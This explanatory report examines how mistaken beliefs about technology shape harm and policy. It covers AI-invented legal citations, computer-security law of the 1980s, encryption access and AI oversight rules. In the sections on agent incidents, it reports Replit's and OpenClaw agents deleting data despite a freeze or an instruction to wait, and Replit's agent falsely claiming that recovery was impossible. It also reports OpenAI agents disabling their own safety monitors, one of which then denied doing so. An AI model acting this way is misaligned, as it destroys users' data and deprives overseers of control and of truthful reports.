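Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, mostly fake citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the non-profit Free Law Project.

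Some lawyers who filed invented cases probably knew that chatbots make them up and didn't check because they were short of time. The publicity around Mata's case should have corrected most of those who took chatbots for search engines, and the programmer Simon Willison expected it to "inoculate" the profession. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. By December 2025 the database held about 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The rise doesn't prove that the warnings failed, because many more people were using AI by then and judges had learned to look for fake citations. But it is hard to believe that none of the lawyers sanctioned in 2026 had heard of the problem.

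Readers can't tell from the database how many lawyers were mistaken about the AI tool and how many were hurried or careless. In a version from May 2026, Charlotin marks the tool as "Implied" in 42 of the 50 latest decisions and as unidentified in another four. A decision that doesn't name the tool is unlikely to establish what the lawyer believed about it. In one of the 50 decisions, the lawyer blamed viruses and malware on his computer.

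Three of the four decisions with a named tool involved specialist legal products, LexisNexis in two cases and CoCounsel in the third. These lawyers may have made a newer and narrower mistake, believing that only general chatbots invent cases. Many legal products retrieve real documents before they answer, which gives a lawyer some reason to trust them. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such products in 2025. A lawyer who knew about Mata's case could switch to a legal product because of it and stop checking. The database entries don't give the lawyers' reasons, so this explanation of the three cases is a guess.

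The remedy depends on the explanation. Training could correct a lawyer who thinks a chatbot searches for cases or who trusts a legal product too much, but it would do little for one who knows the risk and has an hour left before a deadline. A citation checker could help all three. Free Law Project offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. A firm could run it on every brief, whatever its lawyers believed. The software doesn't check whether a real case supports the argument, so somebody still has to read the cases.

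The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in a little over half of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. If he is right, it isn't evidence that lawyers have more accurate beliefs or check more carefully. The recent figures may also rise as he finds more cases. The database grew by 1,622 cases after the December 2025 count, but the 2026 figures total only 1,390, so he seems to have found about 230 older cases late.

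Other errors may be replacing invented cases. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. A lawyer who thinks AI fails only by inventing cases would confirm that each case exists and miss these errors.

### An inbox and a database

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, was the safety researcher who told her agent to "confirm before acting". Willison (2026) reproduces her account from February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent running on a computer at her home, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room in the context, and by her account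 this made the agent lose her instruction. Her screenshots show her ordering it to stop three times in three minutes. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Yue blamed overconfidence. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she was asked whether she had been testing the agent or had made a "rookie mistake". She said it was a mistake and that weeks of success on the test inbox had misled her. By her account, then, she assumed that what worked on a small inbox would work on a large one. People in the experiments on expectations generalized in the same way from answers they had seen to questions they hadn't. If the failure occurs only when the conversation outgrows the context, her trial could not have revealed it.

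Yan draws a different lesson from the incident, that a written instruction isn't an enforced boundary. This is correct, but Yue presumably knew it, given her job, and didn't say she had thought otherwise. Even an expert who knows that an instruction can fail may stop preparing for a failure after weeks without one. The setup lacked a protection such as an approval step in the software or an email connection that couldn't delete anything. Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that it deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

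The Replit case involved several assumptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent more than 100 hours building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's agent. He declared a freeze, forbidding the agent to change anything without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

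SaaStr acknowledges in its account that it had never occurred to Lemkin's team that the version they were experimenting with and the live version shared a single database. This false assumption was about how Replit stored data, so even a perfect understanding of language models wouldn't have corrected it. The team should have checked which database the agent could change before giving it any work.

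Lemkin also seems to have expected the freeze to hold because he had stated it so firmly. He said he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but it isn't clear what they forbade. SaaStr connects them with the freeze, while in a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the remark follows a complaint about a database full of invented people. After the deletion, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, saw the agent break it within seconds and concluded that there was no way to enforce one.

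The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the feature, including its coverage of database changes. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The agent had given a definite answer without the information it needed. SaaStr says this nearly prevented the recovery, so Lemkin could have lost far more by trusting the agent.

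Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which protects customers who make the same assumption as Lemkin, even if nobody corrects it. It also gave the agent the missing documentation and started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would amount to a true freeze.

### Asking a model why it failed

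After both incidents, the agents gave something like a confession. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's agent "admitted" to running unauthorised commands and to panicking when database queries came back empty. SaaStr's later account also attributes the deletion to panic, in quotation marks. Lemkin also had the agent rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. Gizmodo reported that Yue's agent said it remembered her instruction and had "violated" it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* adds that the agent apologised and promised, "It won't happen again."

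A language model generates such statements in the same way as any other reply. People naturally treat them as testimony because a person who says "I panicked" is reporting something that only they could observe. If the context still contains the commands the model ran, the model can list them correctly, but the context holds no record of the calculations that made it choose them. When the user's last few messages are accusations, an apology is a likely continuation whatever caused the error. The people who made up theories of bank machines while a researcher questioned them did something similar.

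Yue's explanation conflicts with the agent's. If compaction had removed her instruction, the agent couldn't have been following or defying it while it deleted her email. It may have picked up the rule again from her later messages and described this as remembering. Yue's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the weeks of success on the small inbox, but she also worked it out afterwards. A copy of the context from just before the first deletion would show whether the instruction was still there. The agent's promise is even less reliable than its explanation, since neither an apology nor a user's correction changes the model.

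These accounts don't err in a consistent direction, so users can't correct for the errors. ChatGPT said a case it had invented was real, while Replit's agent understated the chance of recovery. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had disabled or weakened safety-monitoring systems during internal coding jobs. One of them later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet and hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. If the company that built the models can't yet explain their behaviour, a customer shouldn't expect to learn the cause by asking the agent.

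The agent's answers can still be useful as leads. If it mentions empty queries, the user can check the logs to see whether they did come back empty. The user can test a claim about recovery by attempting one, preferably on a copy. The explanation is the hardest to check, because the user has to run the same task again with one condition changed. A user who accepts "it panicked" might also try the wrong fix, such as writing calmer instructions or asking the agent to be more careful, when the agent's access to the live database is what made the deletion possible.

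### What incident records leave out

Charlotin's database includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. It omits fake citations that nobody noticed and briefs in which AI did no harm. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so nobody can work out how often they are caught. The number of such filings is probably large. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". His coverage is also best for the United States, where court records are easier to get, so the database is a poor guide to which countries have the worst problem.

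Reports about agents are even more selective. Yue and Lemkin both described their troubles in public as they happened, and journalists had an obvious reason to cover a safety director whose own agent ignored her instructions. An ordinary office worker who lost emails the same way might have told nobody. Yue's agent had worked well on the test inbox for weeks, which is known only because it later failed.

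Incident records can also be wrong about what happened. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated. A researcher who used such entries to count incidents by severity would misclassify this one.

The user's beliefs are even easier to get wrong, because commentators often infer them afterwards. The Stack wondered whether Lemkin was gullible enough to accept a model's output without question, thought that scolding it would improve the results, or was trying to provoke a reaction. It called these open questions and noted that he hadn't published all his prompts. Anyone collecting incidents to show that a particular mistaken belief about AI does harm could attribute that belief to him.

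First-hand accounts have a related weakness, since people usually give them after the failure, when they have reasons to prefer one explanation. Schwartz was facing sanctions, and a lawyer who had been merely "negligent, foolish or mistaken" would not have met the test for conscious avoidance. Messages written before anything went wrong are better evidence. Schwartz's requests for "more cases" fit the search-engine belief he later described, and they are hard to explain if he knew that ChatGPT was inventing its answers. Yue's instruction is less revealing, because someone who knew the instruction might fail could have typed the same words.

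## How beliefs about hackers and encryption entered computer security policy

Policy records can be fuller than accounts of accidents. Committees publish their hearings and reports, and archives eventually release drafts, so readers can sometimes see what officials believed about a threat before they chose a rule. But politicians pick the reasons they give in public, and they may use an alarming story to support something they already wanted. Three questions help in judging whether a belief shaped a policy:

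- Does the record state the belief, or did later writers infer it?
- Would an accurate belief have favoured a different rule?
- Do cost, politics or fear of blame explain the choice just as well?

A mistaken belief can appear throughout a record and still make no difference, if a well-informed official would have written the same rule.

### Reagan's question and the directive of 1984

In the film *WarGames*, released in the United States on 3 June 1983, a teenager dials into a military computer, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Kaplan (2016), President Reagan described the plot to his advisers and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off a series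 of memos and studies that led, 15 months later, to NSDD-145, a directive on the security of the government's computers and telecommunications.

MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity* dates the question to 8 June, and the Modern War Institute at West Point also links the film to the directive. Both draw on Kaplan, so they don't add independent support.

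The surviving documents support part of his account. In a note of 7 September 1983, a CIA official reported that a National Security Council staff member had set up a group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after Reagan's question. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, wrote the group's draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The draft extended the 1977 policy to computers, a change the official called controversial because it would alter the NSA's role.

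The timing fits Kaplan's story, but neither the draft nor the note mentions the film. The government also had an administrative reason to rewrite the policy, because Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), had criticised the 1977 version for not clearly dividing duties between the NSA and the Department of Commerce.

Reagan signed the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), on 17 September 1984. It describes extensive use by foreign nations of technology for exploiting electronic systems, which terrorists and criminals could use too. It covers the interception of signals as well as break-ins, and the published text doesn't mention teenagers or hobbyists. This is how an intelligence agency would describe the threat, and it owes little to the plot of *WarGames*. The directive also makes the director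 of the NSA responsible for assessing government systems and approving security standards.

The film's premise was also more realistic than Reagan's advisers may have assumed. Kaplan reports that its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer security expert at the Rand Corporation, who told them that the break-in was plausible. If Kaplan is right about the sequence, the film led Reagan to ask a good question, and specialists then gave him a better answer than the film did. The film would have affected when the government acted more than what it decided.

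Even so, the directive focused on hostile outsiders, although by 1983 many experts thought insiders were the larger danger. Ware explained to Congress that which danger was larger depended on the system. Military computers faced the full technical resources of major powers, and their users had already been through background checks. Businesses faced a minimal technical threat, and their main danger came from staff. An official who knew this could still have written most of NSDD-145 for classified systems. The focus on outsiders is harder to justify for the unclassified but sensitive records that the directive also covered, many of them in civilian agencies with weaker checks on staff.

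The NSA's interest in a wider role may explain that extension just as well as beliefs about hackers do. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), the GAO called the directive a positive step and found it in line with what a House subcommittee had recommended.

### The film at a congressional hearing

That subcommittee, chaired by Dan Glickman of Kansas, held three days of hearings in September and October 1983 and showed a short clip from *WarGames*. Its report, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1984), uses the clip to illustrate how easily an unauthorised person could get into a computer.

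The first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old from a Milwaukee group called the 414s. The group had broken into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where it created an account called "Joshua" after the password in the film. When a congressman asked Patrick when he had first questioned whether breaking in was right, he answered, "Once the FBI knocked at my door." BRG's *Nervous System* dates one of the group's encounters with Los Alamos staff to 9 May, more than three weeks before the film's American release, so the film didn't start the break-ins.

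Patrick resembled the gifted young show-off whom some home users later described to Wash, but his testimony made the break-ins sound easy. Manufacturers shipped computers with standard passwords, which they printed in the manuals. The group got into a Los Alamos computer with one that the lab had never changed. Patrick told the subcommittee that common sense would prevent most such intrusions without million-dollar security measures. Ware suggested that computers disconnect anyone who failed to log in after three or five attempts. People who picture hackers as geniuses may overlook such cheap precautions because they expect hackers to get past them.

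Unlike the film, the subcommittee's report identified people with authorised access as the greatest threat, and it noted that the media had concentrated on hackers. The subcommittee recommended stricter clearance for federal employees who handled sensitive data, along with training on computer abuse. The evidence included a collection of about 1,100 cases kept by Donn Parker of the research institute SRI International. According to Ware, authorised users were responsible for the great majority of these cases.

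Those cases couldn't establish how common each kind of crime was. Parker said that most had come to light by accident and that victims were reluctant to report their losses. The FBI had no accurate figures either, according to a White House (1983) memo on its planned testimony, because it didn't record whether a crime involved a computer. Help Net Security's *The FBI fights computer crime* reports that the head of the bureau's financial-crimes unit later said he had seen no big increase in computer crime, although the film and the 414s had stirred up the media. The experts' view that insiders were the bigger threat was therefore an informed judgement based on a poor sample, though it was still much better evidence than a film.

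### Whether the hacker narrowed the law

Hackcurio, a website about hacker culture, makes the stronger claim that legislators screened *WarGames* while developing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which it calls "the first law regulating hacking". But Congress had passed a computer crime law in 1984, and Florida had one in 1978. The clip in Glickman's hearing was shown to a science subcommittee, and according to its report, the hearings didn't focus on the bills then before Congress.

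*Computer Crime* (1986), by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, traces those bills to a 1977 proposal by Senator Abraham Ribicoff. The proposal failed in two successive Congresses, chiefly because members thought it gave the federal government too much power over crimes that states could prosecute. A House subcommittee held another hearing on 23 September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened. The House Judiciary Committee published the hearing as *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984).

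News about hackers probably sped up legislation on computer crime. Congress considered at least ten measures in 1983 and 1984, and the Office of Technology Assessment attributed the increased interest partly to media reports about hackers. The office also thought the hacker issue was often "blown out of proportion", since dishonest or disgruntled employees were a far greater risk.

The design of the law also changed. Ribicoff's bill had covered entering fraudulent records, using computers without permission, altering data and stealing money or information by computer, all crimes that an employee could easily commit. Representative William Hughes, who sponsored the 1984 law, built it around trespass, meaning unauthorised access to certain kinds of information. The encyclopedia article *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984* quotes a House report from that year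 warning of hackers who could "trespass into both private and public computer systems". The law's focus on trespass is consistent with this belief about hackers.

A legislator who knew that insiders were the bigger danger could still have wanted a law against computer trespass, because the existing laws on fraud and theft left a gap there. An employee who used a computer to embezzle money was already committing a crime. The FBI's Floyd Clarke compared the computer in such cases to a gun, a knife or a forger's pen. But when Glickman asked him whether merely entering someone else's computer without permission was a federal crime, Clarke said not necessarily, if the intruder did no damage and took no information.

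Hughes might have chosen trespass for political reasons even if nobody had heard of the 414s. Ribicoff's approach had failed because it was too broad, and a law limited to classified information, financial records and government computers was easier to accept. Even then, the Senate insisted on removing two sections that would have covered computers used in interstate commerce.

The 1986 law gives the clearest evidence about insiders because the senators who revised the 1984 law explained their choice. In *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), the Senate Judiciary Committee said it wanted to protect government computers from "outsiders". It exempted from one offence, trespass in government computers, employees who looked at files in their own department without permission. The committee thought managers should discipline these employees and that prosecuting them would be excessive.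 It also wanted to address Senators Charles Mathias and Patrick Leahy's concern that the 1984 law could catch whistleblowers. The committee discussed insiders at length and spared them on purpose, which makes it harder to blame *WarGames* for the exemption.

The 414s had a clearer effect on another part of the same law. According to the Senate report, they had gained access to the radiation treatment records of 6,000 patients at a New York cancer hospital and could have altered the doses. The committee then extended the bill to cover anyone who tampers with medical records in a way that could impair a patient's care. This rule seems to come from a hacker story, but it doesn't depend on a false belief. The records were exposed, and the rule applies to a hospital employee who tampers with another institution's computer as much as to a teenager who does.

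The committee cited an American Bar Association survey in which more than half of 283 organisations reported some form of computer crime. The respondents wanted a federal law but thought businesses would prevent more crime by protecting themselves better than the law would, and the committee strongly agreed. A criminal penalty would be a misplaced safeguard if computer owners relied on it and left the standard passwords in place. The committee warned against such reliance, but its report can't show what owners did afterwards.

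### A spare key for the police

Officials and experts broadly agreed that outsiders could break into government computers, but they have disagreed for more than thirty years about whether companies should build a way for police to read encrypted data. The beliefs about encryption that officials rely on when they write the rules matter more here than ordinary users' misunderstandings of it.

People usually picture government access to encrypted data as a spare key. Just as a landlord keeps a copy of a tenant's key and uses it only when necessary, a company or public body could keep a copy of an encryption key and use it only when a judge approves. The US government proposed something close to this in 1993 with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys the government could obtain. According to *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), the government eventually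 abandoned the plan, although police had predicted that their investigations would be "going dark" without guaranteed access. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, many of whom had criticised the 1990s proposals, wrote the report when similar demands returned.

The spare key comparison correctly suggests that somebody besides the owner can get in, but it is misleading about what that access requires. Many messaging systems constantly create new keys and delete them immediately after use, so a thief who breaks into a phone today can't unlock messages intercepted last month. Guaranteed access would interfere with this practice, as M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, notes in its summary of the report. Either someone would have to keep keys that the system would otherwise destroy, or the software would have to provide another route to the messages.

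A system that gives police access to any customer's messages may let an intruder in another country reach millions of people without leaving a visible trace, whereas a burglar with a landlord's key can open only one flat and has to travel there. Intruders took over a similar system in Greece in 2004 and 2005, when they used the wiretapping function built into Vodafone's telephone network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

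Abelson and colleagues also warn that the extra systems needed to give police access to messages would introduce security flaws that are hard to foresee or detect. Worldwide services also raise the problem of who governs that access, because a company that unlocks messages for one country's police will face the same demand from governments that jail their critics, however well the key is guarded.

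Some officials accept that giving police access to encrypted data adds risk, but argue that the risk is worth taking. In a July 2019 speech, William Barr, then US attorney general, asked whether it was reasonable to raise protection from 99% of foreseeable threats to 99.5% if it meant police could no longer get evidence. The figures were only an illustration, but they make the added risk look smaller than it is. Going from 99.5% back to 99% doubles the share of threats that get through, from 0.5% to 1%.

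Barr's argument can be written as a condition for allowing access:

value of the evidence police gain > added chance of a breach × harm a breach would do

Two people can agree on every measurable quantity and still disagree about the decision, because one cares more about solving a kidnapping and the other about protecting a dissident. Correcting mistaken beliefs won't settle that disagreement, but the added chance of a breach is a question of fact. An official who thinks it is close to zero because the key will be in a safe is mistaken about how the system works, and judging the risk acceptable doesn't correct the mistake. Barr's position combines a value judgement with an estimate that the added risk is small. Asking what would change an official's mind can help separate the two. If the official's support for access depends on the estimate, a demonstration that a proposed design fails should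 matter. If the official would want access anyway, the disagreement is about values.

The critics can't supply the missing number either, because they can't measure the risk of a system that nobody has specified. They therefore put the burden on the people who want access. Statewatch's *surveillance keys under doormats* quotes their advice that legislators should reject such demands if they come without a concrete technical proposal and adequate answers to the report's questions. Legislators who picture a spare key can order companies to provide access and leave the details to their engineers, but under this advice they would examine the design before deciding whether to require it.

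Incentives explain much of the dispute, even if nobody holds a mistaken belief. Police take the blame when they fail to prevent or solve a crime, while customers and companies bear most of the harm from a breach. So a police chief who understood encryption perfectly could still ask for access to encrypted data. Companies that sell privacy also have a commercial reason to stress the danger of granting it.

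The argument over encryption was still unsettled at the start of 2026. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest protection for cloud backups from British users, after the UK government secretly ordered it to provide access. American officials said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October news organisations reported a new order limited to British users' data. The European Commission scheduled a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026, to look for ways of giving police access without weakening security. This approach at least addresses the technical question before the legal one, although a safe method may not exist.

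## Beliefs about AI in laws, official reports and institutional rules

Governments have released few internal drafts and memos on AI like those historians can now read on computer security in the 1980s, so researchers have to learn what officials believe from surveys, experiments and published texts. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined US state committees' reports on AI because the wording of a law reveals little about how legislators reasoned. The researchers interviewed no officials and accept that the officials' personal views remain unknown.

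### What legislators know and what gets their attention

The most direct evidence comes from *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), which describes a field experiment on US state legislators run with a think tank. In late 2021, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices, sending each one of six messages at random. The messages contained a story about AI, expert information or, for the control group, only the think tank's background, and each emphasised either technological competition or ethics. All of them included an invitation to a webinar. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for the webinar or attended it.

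Offices were 28% more likely to engage with expert information than with the control group's plain message, and 34% more likely to engage with a story. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective, a result that surprised them because AI is so technical.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) covers only the first step by which a description of AI could affect policy, in which someone encounters the description and pays attention to it. The experiment didn't measure what legislators believed afterwards or how they voted, and it didn't compare true stories with false ones, so it isn't evidence that stories mislead legislators. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. A legislator who clicked on it would have learned something true about how such systems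 fail.

The inboxes that received the emails also received a survey. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, under 2% of those invited. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. People who answer an email about AI policy are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Their answers also don't show how they thought AI would fail.

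Other surveys have the same limitation. Researchers surveyed 524 local elected officials in the United States in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release, but asked mainly about AI's future impact and about particular regulations. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that barely 23% of British members of Parliament felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. That figure measures confidence, so it would include members who firmly believed a mistaken theory of AI. Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its members and staff before designing AI training and found uneven knowledge and large gaps in their awareness of AI governance, according to the IPU, an international organisation of parliaments.

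Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a more recent poll, answered by 40 Ohio legislators in March 2026. Most used AI in their work, but 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more. Among Democrats, 73% supported federal regulation, compared with 28% of Republicans. These percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 7% of Democrats who preferred state regulation would be one person. Using a chatbot to draft a speech teaches a legislator little about how an agent with access to a state database might fail.

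To measure legislators' knowledge of AI, a survey would need questions with right answers, such as whether a model that a company has downloaded still sends data to its developer, or whether a firmly worded instruction can stop an agent from deleting files. It could also include a question about which safeguard the legislator would require. None of these surveys links knowledge to the choice of safeguard.

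Legislators who don't know the answers themselves can rely on staff who do. The US Congress once had such staff at the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, calls a newer technology team at the Government Accountability Office "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, legislatures with more resources also engaged more with the emails, so such outreach tends to miss the legislators with the least help.

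### How a description changed a bill in Idaho

Legislative hearings can show more than a survey because they record how an argument changes along with the text of a bill. Jacobson and colleagues examined how this happened in Idaho in 2019 with a bill on pretrial risk assessment tools, which courts use to estimate whether a defendant is likely to miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. The original bill would have required proof that a tool was free of bias.

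In committee, one opponent denied that the bias existed, and a representative of defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The lawyers were mainly concerned about the existing bail system, which they considered unfair to people without money and which risk assessment would help replace. The bill's sponsor, Representative Chaney, then changed his argument, saying that at a minimum "we need to see inside the black box." He agreed to amendments that removed the requirement to prove a tool unbiased. The legislature unanimously passed a law that opened the tools' documents to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

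It was reasonable to call a tool a "black box" when its vendor kept the formula secret. Publishing the formula shows how the tool calculates its scores, but not whether the tool is fair. A public formula that counts previous arrests can still give higher scores to people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. To check fairness, outsiders would have to compare the tool's predictions with what defendants later did, which public records can help them do.

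Disclosure is a poorer remedy for language models. Anyone can download an open-weight language model and inspect every number in it without being able to tell why it gave a particular answer. A legislator who borrowed Idaho's rule because language models are also called "black boxes" would require disclosure that doesn't explain the model's behaviour.

The description appears explicitly in the Idaho record, but the sponsor's need for votes explains the final rule at least as well as that description does. Legislators also doubted that anyone could prove a tool was free of bias. One of the strongest supporters of disclosure was the head of the American Bail Coalition, whose industry stood to lose business if courts relied on risk assessment. He could have wanted to make the tools harder to sell regardless of what he believed about them.

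An Illinois rule passed the same year raises a similar difficulty. It required employers to notify job candidates and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Representative Flowers warned that notification alone might not address racial discrimination while giving employers cover to use the systems. She had a good point, because a candidate can't tell from a notice whether the software rejects some groups more often than others. In 2021 the legislature passed an amendment requiring employers who relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. Those figures can reveal such a pattern, but the amendment had no enforcement provisions.

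### The duty to have a person in charge

Many AI rules rely on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A recruiting tool that scores CVs would normally fall under this rule, because the law treats many uses of AI in employment as high-risk.

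Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. So there is no record yet of how companies comply with Article 14 or whether it prevents mistakes.

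Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that duties of this kind wrongly assume people can fulfil them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and he considers this assumption unexamined and contradicted by the evidence. He also argues that an ineffective requirement can do more harm than having none. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will supposedly catch the errors, and the agency and the vendor can then blame that person when errors get through. In this report's terms, the reviewer is a misplaced safeguard and the public's confidence in the reviewer is misplaced trust.

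The experiments on overseers support the first part of the argument, though not for every task. People missed most of the hidden defects in an agent's code, and professionals passed on an AI system's bias even while rejecting much of its advice. But some failures come from working conditions. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green telling the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. A government can fix that by hiring more reviewers, but hiring wouldn't help if people were incapable of the task.

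Results also depend on how people and AI work together. Lin cites a 2024 trial in which, compared with physicians working without GPT-4, physicians with access to it scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a follow-up trial using the same cases, the physician and the AI assessed each case independently before the AI combined their assessments. These physicians were 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources. Both arrangements would satisfy a law that requires only a physician's involvement.

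Article 14 doesn't fully fit Green's description, because its drafters knew about the problem. They named automation bias in the text and wrote that overseers should remain aware of it. They also treated oversight as protection against risks that remain after a company has met other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Their assumption that awareness helps is weaker, because in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning about a biased system didn't make professionals any less likely to follow it.

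For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 goes further. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. How much the second person adds depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes:

P(both confirm a false match) = P(first confirms) × P(second confirms | first confirmed)

Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But both reviewers see the same pictures, and the two faces in a false match may look very alike, so the reviewers may make the same mistakes. If the second reviewer confirms 80% of the false matches that the first one confirmed, 24% get through (0.3 × 0.8), which is not much better than the 30% with one reviewer. Officials could estimate these rates by including known false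 matches among the real ones.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. EU data protection law gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to have a person intervene, to give their side and to contest the result. Reviewing an appeal is easier than routine monitoring. A recruiter who would miss an invented graduation year among 300 CVs can correct it once the candidate points it out. Green's evidence about unaided monitoring doesn't show that such appeals fail, but appeals help only people who know that a decision was made about them and have a reason to doubt it.

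Accountability is a weaker reason to have someone review every decision. Lin describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a customer relied on false information from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal held the airline liable even though no employee had approved the answer, and it rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Green fears that making an individual reviewer responsible could draw blame away from the people who bought the system, which would weaken accountability.

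Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it justify using one at all and present evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review this case while somebody can still reject the system. This would take time, and an agency under pressure could produce the justification as a routine formality. The proposal's main advantage is that it treats a person's ability to oversee a system as something to test. Article 14 could work similarly if regulators asked companies to show how many planted errors their overseers catch, not just that the software has an override button.

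### Chinese models and the comparison with Huawei

Unlike Article 14, which depends on an assumption about people, some official texts depend on assumptions about where an AI system's risks come from. On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen begin by comparing these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it.

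A company that uses a Chinese model may face three risks, any of which can arise without the others. If its staff type into an app run by the developer, their text goes to a foreign company's servers. If it downloads the weights and runs the model on its own computers, the text can stay there, but the model keeps whatever behaviour its training produced, possibly including some that appears only in rare situations. And if the company builds its products around one family of models, it may come to depend on the developer for the next version.

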